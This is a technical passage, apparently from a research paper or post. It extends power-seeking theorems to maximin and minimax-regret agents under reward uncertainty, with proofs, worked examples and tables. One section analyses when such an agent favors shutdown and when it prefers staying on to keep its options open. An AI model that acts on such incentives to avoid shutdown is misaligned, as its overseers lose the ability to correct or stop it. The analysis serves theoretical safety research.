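A state's lower bound is often its estimated reward minus a margin of error. If the margin is the same for every state, say α, it does not affect the agent's behavior. Every policy makes the same total number of discounted visits, 1/(1 − γ), so every policy loses α/(1 − γ) in the worst case and the ranking of policies does not change. Gadot and colleagues obtain the same uniform penalty from their general formula. A maximin agent with a uniform margin therefore keeps its options open exactly when an agent that trusts the estimates would.

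Unequal margins do change behavior. Suppose that a is certain to give 5, while b and c could each give anything from 2 to 14, and that the agent maximizes its average reward. The midpoints are 5, 8 and 8, so an agent that uses them as its rewards goes right. The lower bounds are 5, 2 and 2, so the maximin agent goes left.

If we permute the intervals, going right is still the better choice in most versions, because two of the three put the certain reward on the right. But b and c may have wide intervals because they are further away or less familiar. In that case the widths belong to the states, and we should permute only the estimates.

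| What moves | Interval at a | Interval at b | Interval at c | Maximin move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole intervals | [5, 5] | [2, 14] | [2, 14] | left |
| Whole intervals | [2, 14] | [5, 5] | [2, 14] | right |
| Whole intervals | [2, 14] | [2, 14] | [5, 5] | right |
| Midpoints only | [5, 5] | [2, 14] | [2, 14] | left |
| Midpoints only | [8, 8] | [−1, 11] | [2, 14] | left |
| Midpoints only | [8, 8] | [2, 14] | [−1, 11] | left |

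Two of the three versions favor right when we move whole intervals, but none do when we move only the midpoints. In the first case, the members of the orbit that favor options are the unlikely agents that know a distant outcome exactly but are unsure about a nearby one.

The further apart the estimates are, the more extra width it takes to reverse the result. Suppose the estimates for a, b and c are 10, 5 and 0 in some order, where a's reward is known exactly and those of b and c are uncertain by w in either direction. If w is below 5, right wins in four of the six orders, as in the original theorem. If w is between 5 and 10, right wins in only two, and if w is above 10, it wins in none.

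Adding options cannot always make up for this. Suppose the estimates are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, a is known exactly, and every outcome on the right is uncertain by 0.5 in either direction. With two outcomes on the right, the agent goes right with probability about 0.21, compared with 2/3 when all the margins are equal. With ten outcomes the probability is about 0.41, and it stays below 0.5 however many there are, because nothing on the right can beat a when the estimate for a is above 0.5.

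The original proof by swapping still works provided that the swap matches each state in the poorer menu A with a state in the richer menu B whose interval is no wider. Let m be the estimates and w the margins, so that the lower bounds are m − w. The margins stay in place under the swap.

1. Suppose m strictly favors A. After the swap, the counterpart of A's best option has the same estimate that the option had before, and a margin no larger. So B is now worth at least as much as A was.
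2. Every option in A now has the estimate that its counterpart had before, and a margin at least as large. So A is now worth at most what B was.
3. B was worth less than A before the swap, so it is worth more than A after it. Each set of estimates that favors A again has its own partner that favors B.

The other options on the richer side can have intervals of any width. For example, if b's interval is as narrow as a's, right does at least as well as left in the count, however wide c's interval is. The condition fails in the table because both b and c have wider intervals than a.

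Whether it fails in practice depends on how the intervals came about. Regan and Boutilier tested different ways of choosing questions for their simulated user. In a problem about dividing computing resources between servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, a method based on minimax regret needed questions about only 12% of the combinations to find a nearly optimal policy. The corresponding method for maximin used questions on 68%. The regret method focused on rewards that mattered to the policies under consideration and left most of the intervals as wide as they had been at the start. A maximin agent given those intervals would tend to avoid whatever nobody had asked about. Another of their methods always halves the widest interval, which should even out the widths and weaken this effect.

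Gadot and colleagues describe a self-driving car trained in a simulator and then sent to a destination on real roads. They warn that a policy made robust to rectangular reward uncertainty could be so cautious that the car never approaches its goal. Something similar could happen with shutdown. If the designers fix the reward for being switched off exactly but only roughly estimate the other rewards, shutdown has the narrowest interval, so judging states by their worst case favors it.

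The bias can also favor staying on. Suppose the reward for being switched off could be anything from 0 to 10, while two familiar ways of staying on each give exactly 4. An agent that compared midpoints would choose shutdown, 5 to 4. An agent that maximizes its worst case stays on and keeps its options open, because staying on guarantees 4 while shutdown could give 0.

A reader of a worst-case version of the theorems should therefore check whether the ambiguity set is symmetric, meaning that exchanging the outcomes leaves it unchanged. If it is symmetric and rectangular, the agent is indifferent between the outcomes, and its behavior depends on how it breaks ties. If it is not symmetric, the reader should check whether the wider intervals are on the side with more options. If they are, a count over permuted intervals can favor that side even if every agent with this pattern of knowledge would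 avoid it.

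## When rewards are uncertain jointly: who moves first and whether chance is allowed

With a rectangular set, options offer no protection if nature can make all of them bad at once. Options can protect the agent if nature must assign a fixed collection of rewards to states, because giving one state a low reward leaves a higher one for another. The simplest ambiguity set of this kind is the orbit of a single reward function. The agent knows which rewards exist but not which states have them, and it treats every arrangement as possible.

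When rewards are uncertain jointly, more options never lower the reward the agent can guarantee. How much they raise it depends on whether the agent learns how the rewards are arranged before it acts and, if not, on whether it may choose at random.

### From a tendency to a certainty

Let A be the options at the poorer state and B the options at the richer state, and let φ be a relabeling that turns every member of A into a member of B. As before, best(A, r) is the highest value of any option in A under reward function r.

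1. Relabeling options and rewards together changes no values, and B contains the relabeled options. So best(A, r) ≤ best(B, φr) for every r.
2. Let r* be the arrangement that is worst for the richer state. The worst-case power of that state is then best(B, r*).
3. Undo the relabeling on r* to get an arrangement q, so that φq = r*. The orbit contains every arrangement, so q is a member of it.
4. By step 1, best(A, q) ≤ best(B, r*). The worst-case power of the poorer state is the lowest value of best(A, r) in the orbit, so it is at most best(A, q), and therefore at most the worst-case power of the richer state.

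The corresponding result of Turner and colleagues, Proposition 6.6, holds for most distributions over reward functions, while this one holds without exception. The difference comes from the symmetry of the orbit, not from taking the minimum, because POWER is also never lower at the richer state if all arrangements are equally likely. The proof works for any ambiguity set that the relabeling maps onto itself. It also works at every discount rate if, as in POWER, the reward of the current state does not count.

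Taking the minimum instead of the average makes equality more common. If one of a, b and c gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the average optimal value is 1/3 at a and 2/3 at the junction. Worst-case power is 0 at both, because the goal may be out of reach from either. The junction has a useful option outside the copy, which in the original proposition is enough to make the reverse inequality fail, but here it still holds.

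More options also never hurt an agent that must commit to a policy before it learns the rewards. A policy and its relabeled copy have the same worst case over the orbit, because nature can rearrange the rewards to match. An agent in the state with more options can therefore use a relabeled copy of any policy available in the state with fewer and guarantee the same value.

### Three orders of play

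Exact values are easy to derive when each long-run outcome is a single state and the agent maximizes its average reward. Let there be n outcomes, of which the agent can reach k, and let the rewards in increasing order be v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ. Nature decides which outcome gets which reward. (For simplicity, it rearranges only the rewards of these outcomes and not those of the states along the way.)

If the agent learns the arrangement first, it takes the best of the k rewards within reach. Nature can limit the agent to vₖ, the k-th lowest reward, by putting the k lowest rewards there. The highest of any k rewards is at least vₖ, so worst-case power is vₖ.

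If the agent commits to a deterministic policy first, nature assigns the lowest reward, v₁, to the chosen outcome. The agent's guarantee is therefore v₁, however many options it has.

If the agent commits to a mixed policy first, nature knows the probabilities but not which outcome will be drawn. The agent can guarantee an expected reward equal to the mean of the k lowest rewards by choosing each of the k reachable outcomes with equal probability. No other mix guarantees more. If nature shuffled those k rewards at random among the reachable outcomes, every policy would have that mean as its expected reward, so for each policy at least one arrangement gives no more than the mean.

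| Rewards | Outcomes within reach | Average optimal value | Agent learns rewards first | Agent commits to a mixed policy | Agent commits to a deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 2 | 8.33 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 (one goal) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 (one goal) | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 (one goal) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
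| 0, 1, 1 (one hazard) | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 (one hazard) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 (one hazard) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

When three options have rewards 0, 5 and 10 in an unknown order, and the agent learns the rewards before choosing, each extra option adds more to worst-case power than to average power. The second and third options each add 5 to worst-case power, but only 3.33 and 1.67 to the average. If instead only one option is a goal, with reward 1 and the others 0, each option adds 1/3 to the average, while the second adds nothing to worst-case power and the third adds 1.

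On average, each additional option adds no more than the one before it, because it has to beat more existing options. Worst-case power doesn't follow this pattern, since going from k to k + 1 options adds the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th lowest rewards. If some outcomes give 0 and the rest give 1, worst-case power stays at 0 until the agent has more options than there are outcomes that give 0. For example, if only one of 100 outcomes gives 1, an agent that can reach 99 of them has an average optimal value of 0.99 but a worst-case power of 0. If only one outcome gives 0 instead, any two options guarantee a reward of 1, the same as having all 100.

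### Chance as a hedge

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) studies the agent that commits first. The paper defines "robust-reward control" as finding the policy with the highest worst-case expected total reward over a set of reward functions. It describes this problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward function, and compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always plays rock will lose to anyone who notices.

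The agent can randomize once, by picking a deterministic policy at random and then following it, or it can randomize at every state. Eysenbach and Levine prove that a single policy that randomizes at every state can replace any mixture of deterministic policies, because it can produce the same expected visits. The proof requires that a policy's visits not depend on what nature picks, which is true when only rewards are uncertain. In the left-right example, an agent that goes right with probability 2/3 and then chooses evenly between b and c has the same chance of reaching each outcome as one that picks a, b or c evenly at the start.

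In one experiment, Eysenbach and Levine compared methods on 10 simple problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. One method assigned each action its lowest reward across the five functions and optimized for those rewards, as a maximin agent would with a rectangular set. This treats jointly uncertain rewards as if they were separately uncertain, and on average it achieved 56% of the best possible guarantee. Choosing actions uniformly at random, which ignores the rewards, did slightly better at 60%. Eysenbach and Levine's own approximate method reached 91%.

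Gadot and colleagues found a similar loss in performance in a larger test. They drew 1,000 reward functions whose errors were correlated across states and actions, and averaged each policy's results over the worst 5%. Policies built for a joint set did better than those built for sets that treat each state separately, and were less sensitive to errors in the assumed size of the set.

The joint set contains every reward function within a distance α of the estimates. With Euclidean distance, a policy's guaranteed value is its estimated value minus a penalty, which is α times the square root of the sum of its squared visit frequencies. Spreading visits over more states reduces the penalty. For an agent that divides its time evenly among k outcomes, it is α/√k.

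Having more options can then make up for lower estimates. Suppose the estimated reward is 5 for a and 4 for each of b and c, with α = 4. Staying in a guarantees 5 − 4 = 1, while dividing time evenly between b and c guarantees 4 − 4/√2, or about 1.17. The junction is therefore better, even though both of its outcomes have lower estimates than a. If each reward could instead be 4 below its estimate independently of the others, a would still guarantee 1, but the junction would guarantee 0.

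### When learning the rewards is worth nothing

In the table, the junction guarantees 5 if the agent learns the arrangement of 0, 5 and 10 first and 2.5 if it commits to a mixed policy, so the information is worth 2.5. For some ambiguity sets it is worth nothing. Gadot and colleagues prove that the two values are equal whenever the set is convex, meaning that it contains every blend of its members, and the agent may use chance. (The set must also be closed and bounded.)

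The proof uses the minimax theorem. A policy's value is linear in both its visits and the rewards, and an agent that can randomize can produce any weighted average of two visit lists. Under these conditions, neither player gains by moving second.

The orbit is not convex, because an equal blend of the arrangements (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5) gives a reward of 10 at a and 2.5 at each of b and c, which is not an arrangement of 0, 5 and 10. Adding all such blends to the set affects the two agents differently.

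1. The agent that commits to a mixed policy is unaffected. The value of a policy under a blend is an average of its values under the members of the orbit, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The guarantee at the junction remains 2.5.
2. The agent that learns first loses some of its advantage. Nature can now choose (10, 2.5, 2.5), and knowing this gives the agent no way to get more than 2.5 from the junction.

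The same argument works for any k. Nature can choose uniformly at random among all ways of arranging the k lowest rewards over the reachable outcomes, which gives each outcome an expected reward equal to the mean of those k rewards. Worst-case power therefore falls from the k-th lowest reward to the mean of the k lowest.

For an agent that maximizes expected reward, learning that the rewards are an equal blend of two arrangements is the same as learning that the two are equally likely. In the original orbit the agent learns the actual arrangement, but in the convex version it may learn only the odds. Whether an analyst should include the blends therefore depends on what the agent will learn.

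Both conditions of the result matter. An agent that must commit to a deterministic policy can guarantee only 0 at the junction, whether or not the set includes the blends. Even in the convex set, learning the reward function before choosing would raise this guarantee to 2.5.

The values can be equal even when the optimal policies differ. Under (10, 2.5, 2.5), always going from the junction to b is as good as mixing evenly between b and c, but always going to b guarantees only 0 against the orbit. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains an example of this problem. One action earns 3 per step under the first reward function and 0 under the second, and the other action does the reverse. An even mix guarantees 3/2 per step. The two actions tie under the least favorable blend of the reward functions, so a standard method for maximizing the blended reward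 may select just one of them, which guarantees only 0.

Unlike the rectangular case, the joint case does not reduce to an ordinary agent with a single reward function. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a task with several reward functions reduces to a single one only if it ranks policies by a fixed weighted sum of their values. Ranking policies by their lowest value does not always meet this condition, so the orbit results need their own proofs and cannot be obtained by applying the original theorems to a substitute reward function.

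### Preparing a set of policies for the worst reward

In Zahavy and colleagues' setup, the agent sees the reward function before it picks one of its prepared policies. Each reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the kind of item the agent is collecting. Nature may choose any weights whose squares add up to at most 1, so the ambiguity set is a ball, which is convex.

If each feature corresponds to one long-run outcome and the agent has policies for k of them, nature's worst choice is to give each of those outcomes a reward of −1/√k. As k goes from 1 to 4, the agent's worst case improves from −1 to −0.71, −0.58 and −0.50, so every added option helps, unlike with one goal. Zahavy and colleagues prove that when there are d features and each policy's feature shares add up to 1, as they do here, no set of policies can do better than −1/√d, and that in some environments a set of policies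 can reach this limit.

By the minimax theorem, however, a single mixed policy has as good a worst case as a prepared set of policies. An agent that divides its time evenly among k outcomes also guarantees −1/√k. Zahavy and colleagues mention earlier work that finds such a policy by minimizing the length of its vector of feature values, and note that the policies used there have no direct connection to theirs. The policies do differ, but the best attainable worst-case values are the same. The advantage of preparing a set must therefore lie in how well the agent does under reward functions other than the worst one.

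Their algorithm builds a set of policies, starting with one trained on a random reward function. It repeatedly finds the reward function on which the set does worst, trains a policy for it, and adds that policy to the set. They prove that each addition strictly improves the worst case until no single further policy would help.

The proof relies on each set of policies having only one worst reward function. If there is one goal and the agent has only a policy for reaching a, there are two worst reward functions, because the goal could be at b or c. Adding a policy for b does not improve the worst case, because the goal could still be at c. The shape of the ambiguity set also matters. If each weight could vary separately between −1 and 1, nature would set all of them to −1 whatever the agent had learned, so an agent maximizing its worst case would have no reason to learn different policies.

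Zahavy and colleagues first tested the algorithm in a 10-by-10 grid with several kinds of items to collect or avoid. The policies it found favored different items. In a version with ten features, these policies did better in the worst case than those from two simpler methods, one that trained a policy for each feature and one that trained policies on random rewards.

They then measured average performance, which the algorithm was not designed to improve, on 500 random reward functions. The algorithm needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1, while the simpler methods needed seven and nine. This supports the idea that a varied set of policies helps beyond the worst case.

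In a second set of experiments, the algorithm controlled six simulated bodies, with rewards based on their positions and velocities. The worst case again improved as the set grew. The researchers labeled some of the policies it found "yoga poses", even though the algorithm never used the tasks' own rewards. These experiments are about which abilities to acquire before the reward function is known. They do not test whether a maximin agent would move to a state with many options.

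### Learning the rewards after the fork

An agent may also learn the rewards after it has gone left or right but before it chooses among the outcomes on the right. Suppose there is one outcome on the left and k on the right, and exactly one of the k + 1 outcomes is a goal worth 1.

Let p be the probability that the agent goes right. If the goal is on the left, the agent reaches it with probability 1 − p. If the goal is anywhere on the right, an agent that goes right will learn where the goal is and go there, so it succeeds with probability p. The agent's worst-case probability of success is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = 1/2, however many options lie on the right.

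If the agent must instead commit beforehand, its best policy is to choose evenly among all k + 1 outcomes. It then goes right with probability k/(k + 1), which is 0.9 when there are nine outcomes on the right.

So the maximin agent is less inclined to go right when it expects to learn the location, although its guarantee rises from 1/10 to 1/2. Learning the location turns the whole right side into a single hiding place, so the agent hedges evenly between two hiding places instead of ten. An agent that considers all locations equally likely responds in the opposite way. It is indifferent when it doesn't expect to learn the location, but when it does, it strictly prefers to go right if there are at least two outcomes there.

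The probability of 1/2 is specific to the case of one goal. In general, let H be the highest reward, S the second highest and L the lowest. An agent that goes right and then learns the rewards gets H, unless H is on the left, in which case it gets S. The two arrangements that can be worst for it have either H or L on the left, and their values are (1 − p)H + pS and (1 − p)L + pH. The guarantee is highest where these are equal:

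p = (H − L) / ((H − L) + (H − S)).

This gives a probability of going right of 1/2 for one goal, 2/3 for rewards of 0, 5 and 10, and 1 for one hazard. The probability is never below 1/2. Additional options on the right matter only if they shrink the gap between the two highest rewards relative to the overall spread of rewards.

An agent that is not allowed to randomize compares L on the left with S on the right. It always goes right when S is higher than L, and it is indifferent in the one-goal case.

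When the agent commits beforehand, it goes right with probability k/(k + 1) for any rewards that are not all equal. If it favored some outcomes, nature would give those the lowest rewards, so only an even mix achieves the best guarantee. This probability equals the proportion of the orbit that favors right in the original theorem. With a rectangular set and complete ignorance, the same proportion appeared only under a particular tie-breaking rule, but here maximin requires it.

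### A safe outcome on the poorer side

The guarantees above require that nature can assign any reward to any outcome. If one outcome's reward is fixed, having more options can be worse than having fewer. Suppose a always gives 0.4, while either b gives 1 and c gives 0, or b gives 0 and c gives 1.

An agent that must commit to a deterministic policy goes left, because left guarantees 0.4 and committing to either b or c guarantees 0. If the agent can randomize, it goes right and picks b or c with equal probability, which guarantees 0.5. If it will learn the rewards when it reaches the junction, going right guarantees 1. The safe reward would have to exceed 0.5 for the randomizing agent to go left, and 1 for the agent that learns the rewards at the junction.

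The agent that randomizes can do worse when more outcomes could hold the reward. If the reward of 1 could be at any of three outcomes on the right, choosing among them with equal probability guarantees an expected reward of only 1/3, so the agent goes left. The agent that will learn the rewards before it must choose an outcome is still guaranteed 1.

The earlier theorem does not apply to this set, because swapping a and b moves the safe outcome to the right. A weaker result holds if we permute the whole ambiguity set and count the versions, as we did with intervals. For any set U and any of the three orders of play, the poorer state's guarantee under U is at most the richer state's guarantee under φU. The original proof by swapping then shows that the richer state does at least as well for most versions of the set. In this example, the agent that commits without using chance goes left when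 the safe outcome is a, and right when it is b or c. As before, the count is a poor guide if an outcome is safe because it is nearby or familiar.

A method for training agents can produce safe outcomes of this kind. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider agents whose designers can supply only a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward. The ambiguity set contains every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy across the states and actions of a reference policy. The agent commits to the policy with the best worst case over this set.

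We can apply their definition to the left-right example. Let the reference policy spend 80% of its time in a and 10% in each of b and c, and let the proxy give 0 to a and 1 to both b and c. Suppose the true reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. Once rewards are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, only two reward functions have this correlation. Both give −0.25 to a. One gives 2.94 to b and −0.94 to c, and the other swaps those two values.

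An agent that has to pick one outcome stays on the left, because −0.25 is better than −0.94. An agent that mixes evenly between b and c guarantees 1, the average of the two rewards there. The proxy is equally favorable to b and c in both cases, so whether the agent goes right depends on whether it may randomize.

Liu and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, including traffic control and pandemic policy. Their method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier one that optimizes the proxy while penalizing departures from the reference policy. But the correlation places no limit on how low rewards can be for outcomes that the reference policy never visits. Any mix that includes such an outcome has an arbitrarily bad worst case, so additional options help this agent only if the reference policy already visits them.

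## Replacing the strict worst case with regret or a limited adversary

A single far-fetched possibility can determine what a maximin agent does. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) object in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* that planning for the worst case often produces policies that do poorly in most possible scenarios.

One remedy leaves nature's power unchanged but scores a policy by its regret, which is how much it loses relative to the best alternative. Another keeps the worst-case score but limits how far nature can change the rewards. Under both, whether the agent favors states with more options depends on modeling choices that can look like technicalities.

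### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier define minimax regret for uncertain rewards in three stages. The regret of a policy under a reward function is the best value that any policy could have achieved under it, minus the value of the policy itself. The policy's maximum regret is its largest regret over the ambiguity set U. A minimax-regret agent chooses the policy π with the smallest maximum regret:

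minimize over π: max over r in U of (max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)).

If a policy's maximum regret is δ, no other policy can turn out to have been better by more than δ. A low reward counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under the same reward function, so a disaster that no policy could have avoided doesn't affect the choice.

Suppose again that a gives 4, c gives 3, and b gives either 10 or 0. The maximin agent goes left for a guaranteed 4. The minimax-regret agent goes right and chooses b, because going left has a regret of 6 if b gives 10, while choosing b has a regret of at most 4, if b gives 0. If the agent can randomize, choosing a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6 lowers its maximum expected regret to 2.4.

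Minimizing maximum regret also gives an agent preferences when it knows only the range of the rewards, a case in which a maximin agent is indifferent. Suppose there is one outcome on the left and k on the right, each with a reward anywhere from 0 to 1, and the agent must commit to a mixed policy. Its regret is highest when the outcome it is least likely to choose gives 1 and all the others give 0. The maximum regret is therefore 1 minus the lowest of the agent's probabilities. Only an even mix over all k + 1 outcomes minimizes this, so the agent goes right with probability k/(k + 1).

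Wide intervals on the side with more options also deter a minimax-regret agent less than a maximin agent. When a is certain to give 5, and b and c could each give anything from 2 to 14, the maximin agent goes left. A minimax-regret agent that can randomize always goes right and chooses b or c with equal probability, which has a maximum regret of 6, compared with 9 for going left. If it cannot randomize, it also goes left, because committing to b or c has a maximum regret of 12.

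### The fork when the rewards are revealed afterwards

Now let a, b and c have rewards 0, 5 and 10 in an unknown order, which the agent learns after it has gone left or right. Going left has a maximum regret of 10, which occurs when a has reward 0. Going right has a maximum regret of 5, which occurs when a has reward 10 and the agent can get only 5, so the minimax-regret agent goes right.

If only one outcome gives 1 and the others give 0, both directions have a maximum regret of 1, because the goal could be on the other side. If only one outcome gives 0 and the others give 1, the maximum regret is 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

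These preferences match those of the maximin agent. The start gives access to all three outcomes, so the best attainable reward is the same in every arrangement. Regret is then a constant minus the reward received, so minimizing regret is the same as maximizing reward. The two rules can differ only if the best attainable value varies across the ambiguity set, as it does when b might give either 10 or 0.

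The theorem about worst-case power also has a regret version. Let C be everything available at the fork, A the poorer branch and B the richer one, and let the swap φ map every member of A into B. Suppose that φ maps C and the ambiguity set each onto itself, and that the agent learns the rewards after choosing a branch.

1. Let r* be the reward function under which choosing B has the largest regret, and let q be the reward function that φ turns into r*. It belongs to the ambiguity set.
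2. Because φ maps C onto itself, the best value in C is the same under q as under r*.
3. As in the original proof, best(A, q) ≤ best(B, r*).
4. The regret of choosing A under q is therefore at least as large as the regret of choosing B under r*. So the maximum regret of the poorer branch is at least that of the richer branch.

The second step is new. It requires a benchmark that the swap leaves unchanged, which "everything available at the fork" is.

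### How an option can matter without being chosen

The benchmark in regret depends only on non-dominated policies. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) calls a policy non-dominated if it is strictly better than every other policy for some reward function in the ambiguity set. Turner and colleagues use almost the same definition but allow every possible reward function. In one of their environments, alternating between two states is never uniquely optimal because staying in the better one is at least as good, so their theorems can ignore that policy.

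The two definitions count different things as options. When a gives 4 and c gives 3 for certain, c is non-dominated under Turner and colleagues' definition, because some reward functions give c the highest reward. But c is dominated over the agent's own ambiguity set, so removing it would change neither the benchmark nor the agent's choice.

An option that is non-dominated over the ambiguity set can change what the agent chooses, even if the agent doesn't take that option. Suppose there are two possible reward functions and the agent must commit to a deterministic policy.

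| Outcome | First reward function | Second reward function | Maximum regret without c | Maximum regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (left) | 8 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| b (right) | 4 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| c (right) | 14 | 0 | not available | 7 |

Without c, the agent goes right to b. Adding c on the right makes it go left, because choosing b could now mean missing out on 14, which greatly raises b's regret. This cannot happen to a maximin agent, since adding an option on the right leaves the guarantee on the left unchanged and never lowers the one on the right. The reversal disappears if the agent learns the rewards at the junction, because going right then has no regret. It also disappears if the agent can randomize when it commits, in which case it goes right and mixes b and c.

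The theorem's symmetry condition rules out such cases. Swapping a with b or c in the table produces reward functions outside the ambiguity set.

### The cost of computing regret

Regret is harder to compute than a guaranteed value. When rewards are uncertain but satisfy linear constraints, linear programming finds a maximin policy efficiently, but finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, a result that Oh and Kim credit to Xu and Mannor. No known algorithm efficiently solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. Minimax regret is harder because nature chooses both a reward function and the policy to compare with. The value of that policy is a product of the two choices, which makes the problem non-convex.

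Linear programming can solve the regret problem too, given a list of all non-dominated policies, but that list can be very long. Oh and Kim's algorithm for compiling it takes time proportional to the number of non-dominated policies. These policies are the options that matter for regret, so regret takes longer to calculate when there are more of them.

Regan and Boutilier warn against solving for minimax regret state by state, as the standard maximin algorithm does, because nature could then set the rewards differently at each stage. Rigter and colleagues argue that the stepwise method is exact if the uncertainty is independent across actions. That seems too strong when the agent may randomize. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, each worth either 0 or 1 independently of the other. If nature must fix the rewards before the agent draws its action, choosing each action with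 probability 1/2 gives a maximum regret of 1/2. In the stepwise game, nature sees the action drawn and can make it worth 0 and the other worth 1, so every policy has a maximum regret of 1.

Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, study an agent that prepares a few policies and picks the best of them once it knows which of several environments is real. Their example is a rescue team that can train for only a few plans before it learns which roads are blocked. They prove that minimizing the maximum regret is NP-hard even with a single deterministic policy. In their construction, each state stands for a variable in a logical formula, each action makes the variable true or false, and each environment checks one clause. A policy has zero regret exactly when it satisfies the whole formula. Since the best attainable value is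 the same in every environment, the construction also shows that finding the best deterministic maximin policy is NP-hard.

They tested an exact algorithm on six kinds of problems. The largest drop in regret always came from adding a second policy, which removed the regret entirely in a power management problem and in a grid with hidden holes. This is encouraging for anyone who can afford only a few options, but it isn't a general law. For an agent that has prepared policies for some of the outcomes a, b and c, the maximum regret depends on the rewards:

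| Rewards, in unknown order | One policy | Two policies | Three policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 (one goal) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 (one hazard) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second policy removes all regret when there is one hazard, but none when there is one goal. Several of the test problems have obstacles or holes in uncertain places, so they are more like the hazard case, which may partly explain why the second policy helped so much.

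### What the agent compares itself with

So far the benchmark has included every outcome available at the fork. An agent could instead compare its outcome only with those it can still reach from its current state. That agent has no regret in a, because it can reach no other outcome from there. At the junction it can have regret, because it may choose b when c would have been better.

Suppose there are three outcomes in total, and an agent must commit to a mixed policy over the ones it can reach. If the benchmark includes all three, the agent's maximum regret is the highest reward minus the mean of the lowest rewards that nature can assign to the reachable outcomes. If the benchmark includes only the reachable outcomes, regret is largest when nature assigns the highest reward to one of them and the lowest rewards to the rest.

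| Outcomes within reach | Rewards 0, 5, 10: compared with all three | Rewards 0, 5, 10: compared with those in reach | One goal: compared with all three | One goal: compared with those in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Extra options never increase regret measured against the wider benchmark and never reduce regret measured against the narrower one. The two benchmarks agree when all three outcomes are reachable, but they lead to opposite moves at the fork. With rewards of 0, 5 and 10, an agent using the wider benchmark goes right, while an agent using the narrower one goes left into a dead end.

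An equation from Rigter and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. It defines the gap for each move as the best value attainable before the move minus the best value attainable after it. A policy's regret from a given state is the gap for its next move plus the expected regret from then on. Suppose a, b and c give 0, 10 and 5. Going left lowers the best attainable value from 10 to 0, which adds 10 to the regret, and there is no further regret after that. The narrower benchmark leaves out that first gap, so giving up options adds no regret.

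A common approximation can fail in a similar way. It adds up only how much lower each action's immediate reward is than the best available at that state. When rewards belong to states, all actions at a state have the same immediate reward, so every policy would score zero, including one that gives up all its options. In the power management problem of Lutz and colleagues, where rewards are less restricted, using this approximation produced a policy with a maximum regret of 31.5, compared with 5.92 for the best single policy.

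The narrower benchmark is suitable for judging how well the agent uses its position. A claim that the agent keeps its options open needs the wider benchmark, which judges the whole plan, including the move at the fork.

### When regret plus adaptation equals a channel capacity

*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) uses the narrower benchmark, measuring regret against the best state distribution attainable in the same environment. Its theorem concerns an agent that prepares for an unknown reward by settling on an initial distribution ρ over the states it visits. Nature then picks any reward function, and the agent learns it and shifts to a new distribution ρ*. The agent's total loss is the regret that remains after the shift plus the KL divergence of ρ* from ρ, which measures how far the new distribution is from the initial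 one.

With the best initial distribution, the worst-case total cost equals the largest possible mutual information between a randomly chosen policy and a state the policy visits (Theorem 4.1 of the paper). Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity. Here it is the most an observer could learn, on average, about which policy the agent is using from seeing one state it visits.

If only long-run visits count and the agent can reach k distinct long-run outcomes, each a single state, then the capacity is log k.

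1. Suppose the agent starts with an even distribution over the k outcomes. Whatever the rewards, it can shift entirely to the best outcome. This leaves no regret and has a divergence of log k, so the total cost is never more than log k.
2. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best shift has a total cost of max r − log(Σ ρ(s) exp(r(s))), where max r is the highest attainable reward.
3. For any initial distribution, some outcome has a probability of at most 1/k. Suppose nature puts a reward of M there and 0 everywhere else. By step 2, the cost is then at least log k − log(1 + (k − 1)exp(−M)).
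4. As M grows, this lower bound approaches log k. No initial distribution can therefore do better than the even one.

With natural logarithms, the cost is 0 for one outcome, 0.69 for two and 2.30 for ten. An agent that ranked states by this cost would prefer a dead end to everything else. Eysenbach and colleagues use the theorem to describe the best preparation in a fixed environment, not to rank states, but the example shows that a guarantee about regret can get worse as options are added. Capacity is also the basis of empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions influence its future states. Turner and colleagues distinguish empowerment from POWER. So log k can measure either an agent's control over its future or the cost of being ready for every goal.

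Capacity also counts options differently from the power-seeking theorems. Suppose two policies each spend half their time in a shared state and the other half in a state of their own. Both are non-dominated, but half of all observations can't be used to tell them apart, so the capacity is only half of log 2. Eysenbach and colleagues also found a three-state environment in which the best channel used only two policies, although others were optimal for some rewards.

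The paper describes its model of adaptation as idealized. The agent shifts its distribution over states directly, without having to collect data or work out which policy changes would produce the shift.

### An adversary with a budget

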